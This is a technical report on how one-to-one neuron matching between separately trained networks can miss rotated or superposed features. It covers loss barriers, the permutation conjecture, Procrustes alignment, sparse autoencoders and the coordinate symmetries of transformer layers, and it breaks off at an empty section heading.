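# Rotated and superposed features: what one-to-one neuron matching between networks can miss

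## Matching the neurons of two networks, and what a match is taken to show

Neuron matching, or neuron alignment, compares two neural networks that have the same architecture but were trained separately. It pairs each neuron in the first network with one neuron in the second, so that paired neurons respond to inputs, or connect to their neighbours, as similarly as possible. Engineers use these pairings to merge two models by averaging their weights. Researchers who study the internals of networks are also interested in them, because a good pairing looks like evidence that both networks learned the same things.

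A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output by sending a list of numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation vector. Each entry is a unit, and a unit with its own nonlinearity is a neuron. Training starts from random weights set by a random seed. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A run is one training from one random start.

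Two training runs on the same data end with different weights but, very often, almost the same performance. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained one architecture four times on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The four networks ranked the right label first on 58.65% to 58.84% of the validation images. Such similar scores don't show whether the networks learned largely the same features or very different ones that work equally well. (A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as an edge or a dog's snout.) Comparing the weights side by side doesn't show this either, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

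### Reordering neurons leaves the function alone

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the nonlinearity. Row i of W₁ holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Let P be a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying a vector by P reorders its entries. Now replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Since σ acts on each entry separately, reordering before it or after it comes to the same thing, and Pᵀ undoes P:

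W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the output the same for every input x. A change of weights that does this is called a symmetry of the network. In a deeper network, each hidden layer can be reordered independently, and a layer of d neurons has d! orderings. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the total at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 neurons. A training run ends up in one of these orderings by chance. As Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, the usual ways of drawing initial weights favour no ordering, and gradient training treats them all alike.

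This freedom matters when someone averages the weights of two networks. For example, a network might have one input and two hidden ReLU neurons, the first with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the second with incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the output, but averaging the original and swapped networks weight by weight makes every weight 0, so the output is always 0. Undoing the swap before averaging gives the original network.

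### Loss barriers and the permutation conjecture

The standard measure of this damage is the loss barrier. Write θᴬ and θᴮ for all the weights of two networks, each strung out as one long vector, and L for the loss. The barrier is the highest rise in loss along the straight line between them, above the average of the endpoints:

B(θᴬ, θᴮ) = max over λ in [0, 1] of L((1 − λ)θᴬ + λθᴮ) − ½[L(θᴬ) + L(θᴮ)]

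When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. In the example above, the network a fraction λ of the way along the line computes (1 − 2λ)²x. If the task is to reproduce x and the loss is the mean squared error, the loss rises from zero to the mean of x² at the halfway point, then falls back to zero. So there can be a large barrier between a network and a reordered copy of itself.

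Work from 2018 had already found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks, as Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024) recount in *Deep Model Merging*, a survey. Straight lines generally ran into barriers. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the ordering of neurons accounts for these barriers. In their statement, most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members one can permute so that no barrier remains on the line between any two of them. The formal version applies to networks above some width. (Their barrier formula subtracts a λ-weighted average of the two endpoint losses instead of the plain average, which makes no difference when the losses are equal.)

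Entezari and colleagues called the conjecture bold, and in 2021 the support for it was mostly indirect. They proved a version for untrained, randomly initialized networks with one hidden layer. Trained networks have far too many possible neuron orderings to try them all, so they compared networks from separate runs with random reorderings of a single trained network, for which the conjecture holds by construction. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers in the two groups rose and fell together as width, depth and dataset varied. That is suggestive, but two networks with nothing in common to align could also have a high barrier, so finding similarly high barriers in both groups is weak evidence for the conjecture.

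The cases where a search removed the barrier are stronger evidence. Simulated annealing, a form of randomized search, reduced the barrier to zero for some small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It reduced the barrier little for deeper networks. The researchers pointed out that nobody can tell from such a failure whether the right permutation does not exist or the search missed it.

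### Two ways to find the permutation

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the random search with methods that take seconds or minutes.

Activation matching compares what the neurons do. Run the same n inputs through networks A and B and record one layer's activations in two tables, Zᴬ and Zᴮ, with a row per neuron and a column per input. Then look for the permutation P that minimizes the summed squared distance between the columns of Zᴬ and those of PZᴮ. Reordering a vector does not change its length, so when one expands the square only the cross term depends on P, and the task becomes

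maximize ⟨P, Zᴬ(Zᴮ)ᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". The matrix Zᴬ(Zᴮ)ᵀ is a table of scores: entry (i, j) is large when neuron i of A and neuron j of B are strongly active on the same inputs. The task is to pick one entry from every row and every column so that the total is as large as possible. This is the linear assignment problem, the same puzzle as giving d workers one job each out of d jobs, and exact algorithms solve it in polynomial time. Each layer poses its own separate problem. With the permutations in hand, one reorders the rows and columns of B's weight matrices to suit, which leaves B's function as it was.

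Weight matching needs no data at all. Two first-layer neurons with nearly equal rows in W₁ compute nearly the same thing, so it makes sense to pair them. Extending this to every layer means choosing all the permutations together so that the whole weight vector of B lands as close as possible to that of A. For a network with three weight matrices, and so two hidden layers to reorder, this amounts to

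maximize ⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩

The middle term contains both permutations, so the best order for one layer's neurons depends on the order chosen for the next layer. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so a fast method that always finds the best orders is unlikely to exist.

But with P₂ fixed, finding the best P₁ is again an ordinary assignment problem, with the score table W₁ᴬ(W₁ᴮ)ᵀ + (W₂ᴬ)ᵀP₂W₂ᴮ. The first term compares the neurons' incoming weights, and the second compares their outgoing weights, given the current order of the layer above. The algorithm starts with B in its original order. It then visits the hidden layers in random sequence, solving the assignment problem for each while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. It always stops, but it may stop at an ordering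 that no single-layer change can improve and that is still not the best overall.

A third method adjusts the permutation by gradient steps on the loss of the averaged network. It gave the lowest barriers, though by a fairly small margin, and took much more computation than the other two.

On MNIST, all three methods reached a barrier of zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, weight matching produced the first zero-barrier line between two separately trained ResNets, a standard family of deep image networks. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. The CIFAR-10 result required a network 32 times wider than the usual ResNet-20, according to Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*.

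Ainsworth and colleagues noted limits to their result. They constructed two solutions that no permutation connects and that ordinary training would not find, so low barriers depend on training and not on the architecture alone. They also could not find connecting permutations early in training. They doubted that permutations fully describe how separately trained networks are related, and guessed that more general linear relationships link the networks' activations.

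Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguished a weak and a strong version of the conjecture and judged that existing experiments supported only the weak one. In the weak version, any two networks can be connected by some permutation, which may differ from pair to pair. In the strong version, each network gets a single permutation, after which every pair connects. They also offered first evidence that the strong version might hold under certain conditions. If all runs learned the same list of features, one per neuron, it should be possible to put every network's neurons in the same order, and the strong version is much closer to that claim.

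### From a match to shared features

People conclude from these results that two runs learned the same features, since their neurons can be paired. Bürgin and colleagues treat each neuron as implementing a particular feature and write that across runs a layer often realizes "essentially the same set of features", with a permutation as the main difference. Khan and colleagues are more tentative. They reason from loss landscapes full of permutation-equivalent minima that internal representations may be quite similar.

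The assignment problem has a solution for any two tables of numbers, even random ones, so only the quality of a pairing can be evidence that two networks are similar. A low barrier describes the loss of an averaged network, and its link to features is looser than it seems. Ito and colleagues found that sufficiently wide networks merge with almost no barrier without any permutation, once one rescales the outputs. *Git Re-Basin* also motivates activation matching with the idea that two models must learn similar features to do the same task, which is what a match is later supposed to show.

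The broadest claim of convergence comes from interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. One of the three "speculative claims" in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is universality, the idea that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. In its strongest form, universality would let researchers catalogue visual features once, in something like a periodic table, and look them up in every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study each important model from scratch.

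As evidence, they cited neurons that detect curves and neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture, both found in several image networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned against relying on correlations between neurons, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated but still be importantly different features.

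It helps to separate three things that "the two runs learned the same" can mean:

- **Same function.** The networks give the same outputs on the inputs of interest. They may get there by different routes.
- **Same subspace.** A linear map turns one network's activations at some layer, or a part of them, into the other's. Whatever a later layer could read off linearly from one, it could read off from the other.
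- **Same individual features.** The same separate properties of the input appear in both networks, each with its own direction in the space of activations.

Li and colleagues define convergent learning to include both individually similar features and groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces. Universality is a claim about individual features. A low barrier is most directly evidence about function. A one-to-one match of neurons is evidence about individual features only if we assume that the features are the neurons.

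### Features that are not neurons

That assumption often fails. The usual working picture is the one that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*: a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A direction may coincide with a single neuron or run across many. (They admit that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to give, and consider three.)

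Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has units. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature also produces a faint signal for several others. A network can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, meaning only a few are present in any one input.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also have a component with no neurons to match, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a vector that starts as the input embedding and that every layer reads from and adds its output to. No nonlinearity acts on its individual coordinates, and rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

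To find rotated or superposed features, researchers train a second, smaller model called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an SAE with one hidden layer, usually wider than the activation vector it takes in. Training penalizes both errors in rebuilding that vector and the total activity of the hidden layer, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has an encoder that detects it in the activations and a decoder direction that writes it back.

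## Why a one-to-one match can miss features that both networks have

Suppose that two runs learned exactly the same features and differ only in the directions that carry them. How well would a one-to-one pairing of their units do? To work this out, list the strengths of the n features in an input as a vector z, and write the m activations of a layer as

y = Az

Column i of A is the direction of feature i. The second network receives the same z but has its own matrix, so its activations are y = Bz. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) use this set-up in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* for networks with more features than units. This report makes the same assumption as they do, that the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. This simplifies real features, which differ in frequency and often occur together, but it makes the correlation between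 any two units depend only on A and B. The worked examples and chance levels below are original calculations, not published results.

### Rotated features

Take two features and two units. In network A each feature has its own unit. Network B has the same two directions turned by 45 degrees, so its units compute

y₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each unit of B now responds to both features. A's first unit has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each unit of B. A's second unit has a correlation of −0.71 with B's first unit and 0.71 with B's second. In the best one-to-one match, both pairs therefore have a correlation of 0.71, so each unit accounts for only half the variance of its partner.

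B still contains both features in full. Adding its two units and dividing by √2 gives z₁, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives z₂. A method that could rotate B before comparing would find a perfect match. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes one-to-one matching as lining up two clouds of points, one point per input, by permuting the coordinate axes. Here the two clouds have exactly the same shape, but one is turned 45 degrees from the other, and reordering the axes cannot undo that turn.

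With more units the pairing gets much worse. Let A have d features on d units, and let B be a random rotation of it. The correlations between one unit of A and all the units of B are then d entries of a random rotation matrix. Their squares add up to 1, so a typical entry has size 1/√d. Multiplied by √d, the entries behave much like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, an approximation that *How many entries of a typical orthogonal matrix can be approximated* studies in detail. The largest of d such draws is roughly √(2 ln d), so the best partner for a unit has a correlation of roughly

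√(2 ln(d)/d)

At d = 512 this is about 0.16, although a rotation would still match the two networks perfectly. (The formula is only the leading term and runs high. The average at this width is nearer 0.13.)

Forbidding two units from sharing a partner lowers the total match score only slightly. Lifshits and Tadevosian (2021) proved in *Gaussian Assignment Process* that the best one-to-one assignment in a d × d table of independent standard normal numbers has an expected total close to d√(2 ln d) for large d. To leading order, this equals the expected total when every row takes its largest entry, even if some rows choose the same column. Applying this result to a rotation matrix is a heuristic, since the matrix's entries are not fully independent.

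A match this weak is easy to mistake for no relation. On N inputs, unrelated units have correlations of about 1/√N by chance. With 512 inputs, a unit's correlation with its best partner would also be about 0.16 by the same formula if the two networks had nothing in common. With 100,000 inputs, that chance level drops to about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.16 is clearly above chance. Even then, most people would read it as a sign that the networks learned different things.

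### Superposed features

A rotation is easy to reverse with a linear map. But when a layer has more features than units, two networks can share all their features although no linear map converts one network's activations into the other's.

The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. In network A, the feature directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). In network B, the first feature has the first axis to itself, at (1, 0), and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis, at (0, 1) and (0, −1).

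Both arrangements work well when only one feature is present at a time. We can read off the features by taking the inner product of y with each feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. When feature 2 is present alone at strength 1, the inner products are −½, 1 and −½ in A, and 0, 1 and −1 in B. Replacing the negatives with zero gives the correct strengths, 0, 1 and 0, in both.

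Could a rotation or reflection turn A's activations into B's? The Gram matrix AᵀA answers this. It is the table of inner products between the feature directions, so it fixes their lengths and the angles between them. If B = QA for an orthogonal matrix Q, then

BᵀB = AᵀQᵀQA = AᵀA

because QᵀQ is the identity. The converse also holds, since two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation or reflection. An orthogonal map between the networks therefore exists exactly when their Gram matrices are equal. In this example they are not. Every pair of directions in A has an inner product of −½, while in B the opposed pair has −1 and the other pairs have 0.

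Distances between inputs lead to the same conclusion. An input with only feature 2 and an input with only feature 3 are √3 apart in A and 2 apart in B, and rotation never changes a distance. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, point out that the mismatch left by the best rotation is zero exactly when all such distances agree. (They first subtract each unit's mean.)

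Allowing a general linear map M, which can also stretch and shear, doesn't help. A linear map always sends zero to zero, so if B = MA, any combination of features that cancels in A must also cancel in B. But when all three features are present equally, A's activations are (0, 0) and B's are (1, 0). No linear map from B to A works either, because features 2 and 3 together cancel in B but not in A.

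The rows of MA are linear combinations of the rows of A, so an exact map requires B's row space to lie inside A's. A's row space is the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), and B's is the plane perpendicular to (0, 1, 1).

In this small example, the best linear map still predicts 89% of the variance in B's activations from A's. (CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotations, is 0.84.) The fit gets worse as more features share each unit. If both networks drew their directions independently at random, the best linear map would explain on average m/n of the variance, because A's row space covers only m of the n dimensions in which B's rows can point. With ten features per unit, that is 10%. Liu and colleagues saw a similar decline in simulations, where networks with identical features could score close to zero. They note that independent random directions are the worst case, and that two networks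 with similar biases in training may learn related directions.

### Whether training produces such arrangements

Both arrangements in the three-feature example come from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress sparse features and rebuild them. Each network turns a feature vector x into a shorter vector h = Wx and outputs

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

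where b is a learned bias. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The output depends on W only through its Gram matrix WᵀW, so every rotated copy of a solution has the same loss, and the random start decides which copy a run finds. To compare solutions, the researchers first rotated and flipped them into a common orientation.

Separate runs can also end up with different Gram matrices. With three features in two dimensions, a network can form the triangle, or it can point two features in opposite directions and give the third its own axis. If the features are equally frequent and important, the loss is the same whichever two are opposed, so the second arrangement has three equally good versions. The argument about cancelling features rules out an exact linear map between any two of them.

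Very sparse data hardly favour the triangle over an opposed pair either. Elhage and colleagues show that inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss when data are this sparse. Both arrangements handle those inputs without error, so the choice between them depends on the rarer inputs where two or more features are active together.

They also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets. With Wᵢ as the direction of feature i and Ŵᵢ as the same direction scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

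Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3. In the other arrangement, the values are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Both sets add up to 2, the number of available dimensions. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposed pairs and 2/5 for pentagons.

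The most direct sign that training runs can settle into different shapes comes from networks with five features in two dimensions. When the features were equally sparse, they formed a pentagon. When one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution was two opposed pairs, with the rare feature left out. Gradient descent did not move easily between the two shapes and often stopped at the worse one, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the best result.

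One shape holds five features and the other four, so this is not a clean case of the same features in different directions. Two-dimensional layers were also unusually hard to train, and the researchers suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to their toy model. In later toy models with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tended to have longer vectors, and that weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, changed the amount of superposition. Two runs with different settings may therefore differ both in which features they represent and in the angles between those features.

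Correlations in the data also make training runs more alike. In the toy models, features that tended to occur together had perpendicular directions where there was room, and features that never occurred together tended to have opposite ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that, because correlations influence how features are grouped, two runs may put the same mixture of unrelated features into one neuron. Comparing runs may therefore fail to detect such neurons, though it could detect them if each run grouped features at random. A one-to-one match would look excellent even though neither neuron stood for a single feature.

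### What each kind of map can undo

Researchers who suspect that a pairing is missing something can allow a more flexible map between the networks.

| Map | Differences it can undo | What an exact match requires |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Order of the units | Every unit has a copy in the other network |
| Orthogonal | Order, rotation and reflection | Equal Gram matrices |
| Invertible linear | All of these, plus stretching and shearing | Equal row spaces |
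| Sparse decoding, then pairing of features | Different feature directions, including in superposition | Few features active at once, and directions that keep them distinguishable |

Every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so over the first three rows the best fit can only improve or stay the same. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) calls one-to-one matching the most stringent notion of similarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where that strictness is right: word embeddings (vectors that represent words) whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Treating a rotated copy as equivalent would ignore what the axes mean.

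Finding the best orthogonal map is the Procrustes problem. It is activation matching with an orthogonal matrix Q in place of the permutation. With Yᴬ and Yᴮ as the two activation tables, after subtracting each unit's mean, it reduces in the same way to

maximize ⟨Q, C⟩, where C = Yᴬ(Yᴮ)ᵀ

A permutation can only pick entries of C, whereas an orthogonal matrix can combine them. The answer comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as C = USVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and S diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. Substituting this in gives

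⟨Q, C⟩ = trace(S · VᵀQᵀU)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix VᵀQᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1, and the total cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches that sum when VᵀQᵀU is the identity, which means

Q = UVᵀ

Dividing the sum of the singular values by the product of the two tables' overall sizes, ‖Yᴬ‖‖Yᴮ‖, gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Harvey and colleagues credit the underlying result to Peter Schönemann. In the 45-degree example, both singular values are 1 (per input), so the similarity is 2/2 = 1, compared with 0.71 for the best permutation. In the three-feature example, where the best rotation leaves B unchanged, the singular values are 1 and √3, so the similarity is (1 + √3)/3 ≈ 0.91.

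Ordinary least squares finds the best-fitting unrestricted linear map. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) used both the linear and the orthogonal solutions to connect separately trained image networks. They cite earlier work for the claim that permutations alone cannot match such networks' activations.

A more flexible mapping also makes it easier to match networks that have nothing in common. For two unrelated networks with 512 units each, compared on 10,000 inputs, the best permutation would score about 0.03 by chance, the best rotation about 0.19 and the best linear map about 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match. A permutation can only reorder the units, whereas a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable parameters and a linear map has 262,144.

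Allowing any invertible linear map makes a comparison uninformative when there are too few inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) considered layers with at least as many units as there are inputs, where the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent. They proved that a similarity score that ignores all invertible linear maps is the same for all such representations, because some invertible map turns any such table of activations into any other. Williams and colleagues found that, on convolutional image networks, comparisons allowing a wider range of maps needed more inputs before their scores stabilized. Fitting the map on some inputs and scoring it on others removes most of this chance agreement.

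A second weakness, which more data cannot fix, is that a flexible map can line up a feature with a mixture. Elhage and colleagues regard "cat" and "car" as features, but "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" as mixtures. In the 45-degree example, Procrustes alignment would score 1 even if the sum and the difference were the properties that network B uses. A perfect score shows that the activations have the same geometry, but not which directions are the features. A general linear map also discards scale. Kornblith and colleagues observe that scores that such maps leave unchanged give the same result whether two networks agree only in the directions where activations vary most or only in those where they vary least.

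Sparse decoding is meant to identify which directions are the features. If z₁ and z₂ followed independent normal distributions with equal variance, any rotation of them would too, so the original axes couldn't be identified from the activations. But if each is usually zero, the activations lie mostly along the feature directions, which makes those directions identifiable.

Liu and colleagues give two conditions under which decoding can succeed, based on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The first is that at most k of the n features are active at once, with k much smaller than n. The second is that the matrix A roughly preserves distances between sparse vectors. Random directions very probably meet the second condition when the number of units is at least on the order of k ln(n/k). For 10,000 features with 20 active at a time, that is about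 124 units, times a constant. The three-feature example has too few units to allow more than one active feature at a time. When features 2 and 3 are equally active, B's activations are zero, just as they are for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

These guarantees assume A is known. For a trained network, researchers also have to learn the directions, usually with an SAE, and they do so separately for each network before pairing the latents. This added freedom can let latents match even when the networks share no features. In the extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every input could reconstruct all the activations of any network on those inputs. Two such dictionaries would match perfectly, because each latent would have a partner that is active on the same single input. A match between latents is better evidence of a shared feature when the dictionaries are much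 smaller than the set of inputs and the pairing still holds on new inputs.

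## Which changes of coordinates each part of a network allows

The right map for comparing two runs depends on which part of the network the activations come from. When a layer's activations h are next multiplied by a weight matrix W, multiplying h by any invertible matrix M can be undone by replacing W with WM⁻¹, because WM⁻¹Mh = Wh. The outputs and the loss stay the same, so minimizing the loss does not favor the old coordinates over the new ones. But when a nonlinearity or a normalization step comes before W, only some matrices M can be undone by changing W.

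A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or pieces of words, and keeps one residual stream vector for each token. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies an ordinary hidden layer to each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add to it.

### Neurons in an MLP

A change of coordinates M gets through a nonlinearity σ if there is a matrix N such that

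σ(Mv) = Nσ(v) for every vector v

Multiplying the incoming weights by M and the outgoing weights by N⁻¹ then leaves the network's function unchanged. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such M the intertwiner group of σ.

For ReLU, we can find which M satisfy ReLU(Mv) = N·ReLU(v) for all v by comparing where the two sides have kinks. Each entry of N·ReLU(v) is a weighted sum of the ReLU(vⱼ), so it can only have a kink where some vⱼ is zero. Entry i of ReLU(Mv) is ReLU(mᵢ · v), where mᵢ is row i of M, and its kink is where mᵢ · v = 0. For the kinks to coincide, mᵢ · v must be a multiple of a single coordinate, cvⱼ. The factor c must also be positive, because when every entry of v is negative, N·ReLU(v) is zero but ReLU(cvⱼ) with a negative c is not.

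In a ReLU layer, the change of coordinates M can only reorder the neurons and rescale each one by a positive factor, for example by doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, allow reordering but no rescaling.

Many language models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden value is the product of two projections of the input, only one of which goes through a nonlinearity. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out that one can multiply the other projection by any nonzero factor and divide the outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the output. The factor can be negative, so a correlation of −1 between two of these neurons is as good a match as +1.

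None of these layers allows rotations. Godfrey and colleagues speculate that this may justify the common practice of studying single ReLU neurons instead of arbitrary combinations of them. This restriction makes the neurons' coordinates special to the computation, but features can still be superposed or spread over many neurons.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three short vectors for every token: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head averages the values with these weights. The head then multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream.

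Nothing in this calculation acts on a single coordinate of a query, key or value. If M multiplies the queries and the inverse transpose M⁻ᵀ multiplies the keys, the scores stay the same:

(Mq)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

Likewise, any invertible matrix can multiply the values if its inverse multiplies W_O on the right. One can also reorder whole heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that, for all but a negligible set of weights, these are the only symmetries of an attention layer.

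Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, reduces this symmetry. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens, and M cancels only if it commutes with R at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. In a head with 64 dimensions, the allowed changes to the queries and keys therefore have 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. The allowed changes to the values and the output matrix stay the same, because R is not applied between them.

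Matching individual query coordinates across runs therefore makes little sense. With rotary encoding, one can compare corresponding pairs of coordinates, since they rotate at the same speed in both runs, but the axes within each pair remain arbitrary. A head's attention weights and output are better to compare because they do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

### The residual stream

Most current transformers normalize the residual stream before each read, so a rotation of the stream has to pass through this step too. A common method is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Write this as Γn(x), where Γ is a diagonal matrix of gains and

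n(x) = √d · x/‖x‖

for a stream with d dimensions. The gains single out coordinates, so they have to go first. A weight matrix W always follows the normalization, and WΓn(x) = (WΓ)n(x). One can therefore replace W with WΓ and set every gain to 1 without changing the function.

What remains of the normalization commutes with any orthogonal matrix Q, because Q preserves length:

n(Qx) = √d · Qx/‖Qx‖ = Qn(x)

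Now multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the right, and every matrix that writes to it by Q on the left. The embeddings and the biases of the writing layers also get a factor of Q. If the stream entering a block is Qx instead of x, a reading matrix computes

WQᵀn(Qx) = WQᵀQn(x) = Wn(x)

These are exactly the numbers the block computed before, so every MLP neuron and attention head behaves the same way. The block's update u becomes Qu, and the new stream is Qx + Qu = Q(x + u). The next block also receives a rotated stream, so the same argument applies to it. At the end, the matrix that turns the stream into predictions cancels Q.

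All layers must share the same Q. Each block adds its update to the stream, and no weight matrix converts the stream's coordinates between blocks, so the stream and every update must use the same coordinates.

*SliceGPT* (2024) states this result as a theorem for RMSNorm transformers and uses it to compress language models. *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to run models with 4-bit numbers, and notes that the normalization has to come before each block. If it came after the residual addition, its gains would rescale the stream, and the skip path has no weight matrix to absorb them.

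Could a more general matrix pass through the normalization? *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that invertible matrices in general do not commute with it. In fact, only orthogonal matrices and their multiples work. Suppose n(Mx) = Nn(x) for every nonzero x. The left side always has length √d, so N preserves length and is orthogonal. N⁻¹M then sends every vector to a positive multiple of itself, and only a multiple of the identity does that. So M = gN for some positive number g. Li and Shen include this overall scale in their list of symmetries. (It is very slightly inexact in practice, because implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

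Some transformers use LayerNorm, which first subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries. This amounts to multiplying x by

C = I − 11ᵀ/d

where 1 is the vector of all ones. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this step makes the all-ones direction special, so most rotations do not commute with it. A LayerNorm network allows only the rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones line in place.

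A network with LayerNorm can be converted into one that allows any rotation of the stream by centering the stream earlier. Every layer reads the stream through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean, so the component along the all-ones direction never affects the output. Replacing each writing matrix V with CV, where C subtracts the mean, and centering the embeddings and output biases in the same way therefore leaves the function unchanged. The stream then always has mean zero, so LayerNorm's subtraction does nothing, leaving RMSNorm plus a bias that the next layer can absorb.

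Two LayerNorm networks can compute the same function even if their streams differ along the all-ones direction in a way that no linear map predicts. Subtracting each activation vector's own mean before comparing the networks removes this difference. Procrustes alignment usually includes subtracting each unit's mean over inputs, which is a separate step.

The table shows how freely the coordinates can be changed in each part of ViT-Base, a transformer that treats image patches as tokens. ViT-Base has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads, and does not use rotary encoding.

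| Part | Allowed changes | Freedom in ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Permutation | 3,072! orderings in each block |
| Attention heads | Permutation of whole heads | 12! orderings in each block |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix | 4,096 parameters in each head |
| Values | Any invertible matrix | 4,096 parameters in each head |
| Residual stream, after conversion to RMSNorm | One orthogonal matrix for all blocks, and an overall scale | 294,529 parameters in total |

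A convolutional ResNet also has a running set of activations that each block adds to, but the standard design applies ReLU to them after every addition, so the channels can only be permuted and rescaled by positive factors. Blocks joined by a plain skip connection must share the same permutation, for the same reason that a transformer's layers share one rotation.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, studied why neurons in two networks matched better when the second network copied and froze the first one's early layers. They built a version of ResNet-20 without the ReLU after the addition, which made the residual stream fully linear. The effect was about the same with and without the ReLU, so a fully linear stream did not seem to be the cause.

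### Rotating a trained network and retraining it

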